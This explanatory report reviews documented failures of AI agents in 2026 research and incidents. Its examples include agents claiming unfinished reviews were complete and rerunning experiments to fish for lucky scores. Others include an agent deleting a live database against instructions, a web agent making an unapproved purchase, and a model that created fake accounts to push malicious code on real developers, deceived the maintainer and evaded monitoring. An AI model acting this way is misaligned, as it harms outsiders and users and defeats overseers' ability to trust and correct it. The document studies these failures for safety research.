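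*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers interacted with a group of agents in a live laboratory. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, files and a lasting memory, and they could run computer commands. Some researchers made normal requests, and others tried to cause trouble.

The report describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and used resources without limit. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task when the state of the system showed that it had not.

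A security expert would recognize most of these failures, and people also fall for impostors. Adopting another agent's unsafe habits is a less familiar fault in computers, though people pick up such habits from colleagues. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and chose representative cases, so the study shows that these failures are possible but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

### Research projects

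Two studies from 2026 gave agents research problems that people had already solved but whose solutions the agents had not seen. The studies found different kinds of failure.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent method, developed by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

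GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower. With equal training time, and excluding the gain from rerunning experiments, it achieved 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance, although the agent claimed that it had.

Both agents repeated almost identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, a single run will on average be no better than the baseline, but the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points better. The agents' working notes show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own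 at all. Both reports also presented borrowed ideas as new.

Human researchers sometimes select lucky results and exaggerate the originality of their work, so these failures do not count as unexpected under the human test. Earlier lists also included them, under names such as reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The researchers who wrote the papers graded Claude's work as they would a conference submission and gave it 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

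Before the experiments, the researchers asked twelve of their coauthors what they expected. This makes the study unusually suitable for the forecast test. (Some questions received only eleven answers.)

| Question | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Would a paper earn at least a "weak accept"? | 30% chance (median) | No |
| Would the agents find anything of interest to the human authors? | 60% chance (median) | Yes, a few minor results |
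| Would they take shortcuts a skilled researcher would avoid? | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
| Would they get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve? | 9 of 11 said yes | No |
| Would the final paper have obvious formatting faults? | 7 of 11 said yes | Yes, both were too long |
| Would they select only the favourable results? | 7 of 11 said yes | The researchers found no evidence of it |
| Would they misreport whether an experiment had worked? | 4 of 11 said yes | Not in the final papers |

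The clearest surprises were cases where the agents did not fail as expected. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one fault themselves. Subagents, which are copies the main agent starts for part of a job, invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

The agents failed mainly because of poor judgement. One planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but stopped after five hours when the first gave some positive results. Other AI models reviewed the work and correctly identified serious weaknesses, but the agents added caveats to their papers instead of changing the research. The agents also forgot instructions and left more than half of their usage budget unspent.

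When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made the opposite mistake and spent its full $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. Both agents showed poor resource awareness, but a manager who had prepared for an agent that stops too early would not have been ready for one that runs out of money.

Earlier lists covered at least some of these problems. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) described six failure modes from four attempts to have agents write research papers. One was losing memory and context during long tasks, which closely resembles forgetting instructions.

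Kirgis and colleagues found that agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, whereas Epoch AI's agents tried to get better scores through luck. One possible reason is that Epoch AI set a numerical target, which an agent can reach partly by luck, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a convincing paper. The models and tools also differed, and there were too few projects to tell which of these differences mattered.

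### False reports of completion

An unfinished job does less harm if the agent says it is unfinished. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents disclose this. They asked twelve models to review every file in a collection, for example to check mathematical proofs or decide whether payment software was ready for release. The tools worked, and each collection was small enough for the models to process in full.

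The researchers checked each run's record to see which files the agent had opened, and counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. They had also planted one to four defects in each collection.

| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
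| Left files unread and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread but claimed a full review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

In 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention that it hadn't. The figure ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. If the agents that read every file reported no gaps, about 63% of the reports that mentioned no gaps came from incomplete reviews. The wording of a report therefore didn't reliably show whether the agent had done the work.

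More capable models were no more likely to disclose that a review was incomplete. In a separate experiment with six models, requiring the agent to divide the work among subagents led it to read more files. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues designed the collections to be demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false reports. The study also had no human reviewers for comparison, and people sometimes sign off on documents they haven't read.

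One likely cause is training that rewards reports of success without checking that the work was done. Smyth and colleagues did not test this, but OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for reporting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in this study were misleading. Agents may have learned to report that a task is impossible, but not that they skipped part of a task they could have completed.

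False reports also occur in ordinary software work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. In one session, an agent said its change would ensure a database's tables existed before other programs used them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors as before, because the new code discarded every database command that began with a comment, and all of them did.

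Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares an agent's report with the record of what the agent did. Using GPT-6 Astra, the detector scored 93% on a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally. The same model scored about 80% when the researchers gave it the records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Giving the checker a list of known types of false claim therefore seems to help, provided that it can also see the agent's actions.

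### Sorting failures from transcripts

Researchers build lists of failures by reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what agents did. To test whether a list is clear, they have several people sort the same failures and measure how often they agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 20% by chance, κ is 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

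MAST, a widely used list by Cemri and colleagues, covers failures in systems of several cooperating agents. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes how they derived the list's 14 failure modes from 150 transcripts. These modes include abandoned goals. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives rates of 7.4% for agents drifting from the assigned task and 6.2% for agents stopping before it is complete.

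In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) classified 170 failed runs by the first mistake the agent did not recover from. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort 16,118 problems from real programming sessions and checked a sample by hand.

| Classification | Categories | Agreement between people | Cases outside the categories |
|---|---|---|---|
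| MAST | 14 | κ = 0.88 | No figure |
| Barke and colleagues | 9 | κ = 0.89 | At most one of 45 new runs |
| Tang and colleagues | 7 | 79% identical labels | 0.34% |
| Yang and colleagues, false claims only | 11 | κ = 0.76 | 56 of 395 claims unresolved |

Yang and colleagues could not classify the 56 claims because the records did not show what had happened, so these were not necessarily new kinds of failure. The published percentages for Barke and colleagues' 45 new runs account for 44 of them.

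The small number of cases that fit no category suggests that new kinds of failure are rare, but Tang and colleagues developed their categories from the problems they were classifying and revised them until they fitted. They also counted only problems that a developer had noticed and complained about. Barke and colleagues' result is stronger evidence because they fixed their categories before applying them to the 45 runs.

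Broad categories can also hide unusual failures among ordinary ones. Barke and colleagues' "invention of new information", the main cause of about one failure in ten, would include both Claudius's imaginary colleague and a made-up order number. Narrower categories may leave more gaps. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared three failures with MAST and found that one did not fit any single entry.

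Knowing the possible kinds of failure isn't enough to predict which one will occur, because the causes vary between tasks. In Barke and colleagues' study, missing information from the user caused a third of the failures in a retail customer-service test but none in a set of web and file tasks, where security blocks and access restrictions caused about a fifth. Those blocks and restrictions caused none of the customer-service failures. The cause may be uncertain even after a failure. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that AI judges given identical information sometimes disagreed about why a run had failed.

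### A side effect of narrow training

Some failures come from training that seems unrelated to them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions about subjects other than programming. Researchers now use the term "emergent misalignment" when narrow training causes bad behaviour in many other areas.

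This is one of the better candidates for an unexpected failure. A person who learned to write insecure code would be unlikely to become hostile to humanity as a result, although no experiment has compared people with models in this way. Betley and colleagues also collected evidence relevant to the forecast test. Before publication, they showed other researchers a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising. Such ratings are weaker evidence than predictions made before an experiment, but the respondents did not know which results were real.

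Later work suggests that the effect is partly predictable once people know to look for it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect varied considerably between questions. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how badly the model would answer it afterwards. A developer could use such measurements to choose which questions to test first.

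Models can also start to misbehave without deliberately harmful training data. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave more widely. Standard safety training removed the problem in tests that resembled ordinary chat, but not when the models worked as agents. A company that tested only conversations would have wrongly concluded that the problem was gone.

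### Which failures have faded

Technical obstacles stop agents much less often than they used to. Kirgis and colleagues expected the agents to get stuck on computing errors, but they were wrong. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, an agent had already built and released an iPhone app. Tang and colleagues found that the overall rate of problems in real programming sessions fell over time.

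Tang and colleagues found that as the total number of problems fell, inaccurate reports made up a growing share of those that remained, as did cases in which an agent broke an explicit instruction. False reports may not have become more common, but they did not decline as quickly as other problems.

Newer models also continue to take credit for existing ideas. Epoch AI gave its research task to GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the human method. Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, but did not mention it in its report. Its notes and actions showed where the idea came from, since it had searched the files it was given for the method's name.

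## Failures that reached real users and systems

When an agent fails in real use, the evidence comes from whoever was affected and from the company that built the agent. Their accounts are less complete than the results of a controlled test, where researchers choose the task and can keep the damage inside a laboratory, but they show which failures get past the precautions people actually take.

### The deleted database

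In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web application with an agent from Replit, a company whose customers create software by describing what they want. He posted about the project daily on X. He had told the agent not to make any more changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

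When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run the command against his instructions and said it had panicked. It also told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating customers' live databases from their development databases and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

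People have also deleted live databases by mistake, as an engineer at the software company GitLab did in 2017. The false statement about the backup was also a known type of failure, but it could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it. His instructions were clear, but the model disregarded them, and its permissions let it reach the live data. The agent's claim that it panicked is weak evidence of the cause, because a model produces such explanations afterwards in the same way as any other text.

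Replit's main remedy was to change the agent's permissions, which allows a forecast that doesn't depend on the agent's obedience.

### A dozen eggs

In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen through his Instacart account for $31.43, including fees and a tip. Fowler had not asked it to buy anything, and OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for approval before a purchase. He found out after the order had gone through. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguard had failed and said the company would improve it.

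The instructions were slightly ambiguous, since a human assistant might also have taken "find" to mean "buy", though few would have spent $31 on eggs without checking. A request for approval would have cleared up the misunderstanding. Operator's permissions let it complete the purchase without one because the safeguard relied on the model to identify when approval was needed.

OpenAI had reported in Operator's system card, which describes its pre-launch tests, that the model asked for confirmation on a set of risky actions 92% of the time on average. If real purchases were like those tests and independent of one another, someone who made 20 purchases would have an 81% chance of at least one going through without approval. OpenAI could therefore have predicted that this would happen to some user, but not which user or which purchase.

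### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has published an unusually detailed account of a more serious case. In July 2026, it tasked seven models with breaking into a simulated network and retrieving a protected piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff gave the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking in order to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

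| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it then concluded that the target network used software from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and searched there for related projects. It submitted a change containing malicious code to a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It also created several fake accounts and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change.

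An outside developer warned that the code was malicious. Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake" and pretended to fix it while trying to add the malicious code again. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that it told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." The maintainer never approved the change, and Mythos 5 continued until it reached the limit on how much text it could process. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

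In its record of the run, the model also misleadingly referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if the designers of the exercise had invented them. Someone who trusted that description would have concluded that no real person was involved.

Nobody at the institute was monitoring the agents' actions during the runs. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. Staff discovered them on the 28th, when the security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. An agent that did the same things without using Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

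AISI now requires a reason for giving agents internet access in these exercises. It is also introducing checks that each exercise can be solved in the intended way, and monitoring that can block actions during a run. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour that staff might have missed.

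### Why it happened, and whether anyone expected it

The agents needed internet access to contact anyone, so their permissions were part of the cause. But AISI gave the other models internet access too, and Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, so the choice of model also mattered a great deal. The runs were not fully independent, however, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

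The instructions also contributed. Some mistakenly barred the agent from the part of the network it needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden part in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. But the institute also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs with correct instructions. Staff had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because the need for such an instruction had not been clear with earlier models.

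Models had lied and broken rules to complete tasks before, so this was broadly a known kind of failure in a new setting. But it nearly passes the three tests of unexpectedness described earlier. AISI had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way, and a human contestant in a hacking exercise would be very unlikely to attack a stranger to win. Nobody had recorded formal predictions, but AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable and did not anticipate behaviour this severe. In Anthropic's pre-release tests, the behaviour of Mythos 5 had been roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8.

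### Telling the model that the target was real

One possible explanation is that Mythos 5 mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise. If so, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces a study of this question, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

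The researchers replayed the worst run, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted its code, with a simulator in place of the real internet. On long jobs, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

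Once the summary contained about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when the researchers asked it separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications. The researchers counted preparing a harmful action as continuing the attack, even if the model didn't carry it out. When they also added a section that read "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

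With so few replays, the true rate after that last change could be from about 4% to 30%. The model might also give such orders less weight in its own summary than in instructions from developers and users, where they normally appear. Even with these limits, anyone who had forecast the model's behaviour from its answers would have expected it to stop, and would have been wrong in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications.

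This failure was also very consistent, so running the agent again from the same point would not have helped. By contrast, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in only about a fifth of the original runs. Given those results, a forecaster would have rated the chance of a run going wrong as fairly low at the start and very high by the time the malicious code was ready. XenoSpectrum's summary of the October findings similarly reports that recognising the harm early made an attack less likely, but that the model almost never stopped once an attack had begun. A check halfway through such a job is therefore much more useful than a question beforehand.

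Most of the other models showed the same mismatch. In the main comparison of seven models, six often attacked in replays where they would say, if asked, that an attack would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. But the size of the mismatch depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch.

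The researchers also identified 15 types of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file meant for AI coding assistants as evidence of simulation, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it cited the year being 2026, although it was itself released in June of that year. Every clearly bad argument supported the conclusion that let the task continue. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured conclusions that help a model finish its tasks, but they had no access to the training and call their evidence indirect.

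### The same temptation in 100 scenarios

To find out whether the July case was an isolated event, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. In each, the model had already failed several times at a hacking exercise and could try to get around the problem by attacking an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
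|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
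| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but the reasons in the last column support different forecasts for them. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it could not see how to carry out an attack, so it might attack if given an easier opportunity. These reasons come from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what determined their behaviour.

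Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 looked similar in Anthropic's pre-release tests but differed widely here. This test may account for part of the gap, because Opus 4.8 ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with more space.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, and Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned being tested in only 2% of its runs. If the newer models did behave well for that reason, their low rates would poorly predict how they behave when they don't suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently on the real internet.

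### Agents connected to the internet by mistake

Anthropic has found four more cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and describes them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). These also happened during hacking exercises. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside company had set up the exercises incorrectly, leaving the connection live. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.

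The behaviour resembled that in the AISI case, but the false instructions explain more of it here. The permissions were also unintended. An engineer who believed Claude had no internet access, and so predicted that it could not harm outsiders, would have reasoned correctly from a false premise. Not every model persisted. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* describes a research model that at first mistook the internet for a simulation, then recognised a real company's name and treated the company as off-limits.

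When Anthropic replayed these cases, severely harmful actions fell from 82% to about 31–33% in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In AISI's 100 scenarios, the same two models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% and 0.3% of runs. The studies counted different actions, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the large gap suggests that a model's rate of misconduct in one setting may be a poor predictor of its rate in another, even when both are hacking exercises.

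Claude was not the only model involved in such incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite 2026 cases involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google.

### What incident reports can prove

A single well-documented incident is enough to show that a failure is possible. It can't show how often the failure happens, because the number of published incidents depends on three quantities:

published incidents = number of runs × failure rate × share of failures that someone notices and publishes

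Outsiders usually see only the reported failures, not the total number of runs, because successful runs rarely make the news. Ten published database deletions could come from ten thousand runs or ten million.

Incident databases collect published cases but have the same limitation. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, includes both the Replit and Operator cases. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, up 56% from 149 the year before. This increase alone doesn't show whether the failure rate rose or fell. If people reported the same share of failures in both years, the rate would have risen by 56% if AI use stayed the same, but fallen by 22% if use doubled.

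The databases also favour failures that people notice and can publicise. Lemkin had a large audience and Fowler had a newspaper column, and both noticed the failure quickly. People may never notice a changed figure in a long document, so a database could contain many obvious deletions and almost no silent errors even if silent errors were far more common. Each case also counts as one entry, however much harm it did.

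Companies can do better because they have records of runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three of its four incidents. It found the fourth in a set of records that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records from tests, training and other internal sources. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

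| Runs counted | Number of runs | Known incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records in Anthropic's wider search | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
| Records with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Hacking tests in Anthropic's first search | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| AISI's exercise | 122 | 10 | 1 in 12 |

The highest rate is almost ten million times the lowest. AISI counted less serious actions too, but the gap exists mainly because most of Anthropic's records gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. A company that wants to forecast its own agent's behaviour should use runs that resemble its own work, and none of these rates comes from ordinary customers. The closest available figure, which measures a warning sign rather than a failure, comes from OpenAI. Järviniemi and colleagues report that the company found models showing awareness of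 being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. That traffic was real work, so a model can believe it is in a simulation even outside tests.

A search of the records can miss failures that are hard to recognise, even when the records are complete. Anthropic concluded that its usual monitoring program would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the four incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. Using Claude to review the records has a similar weakness, because models often make the same mistakes.

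A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. The five other models in AISI's exercise had no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, but a true rate of 2% would still produce that result about 40% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 independent, properly checked runs without one.

After the incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty and did not quantify how often such failures occur.
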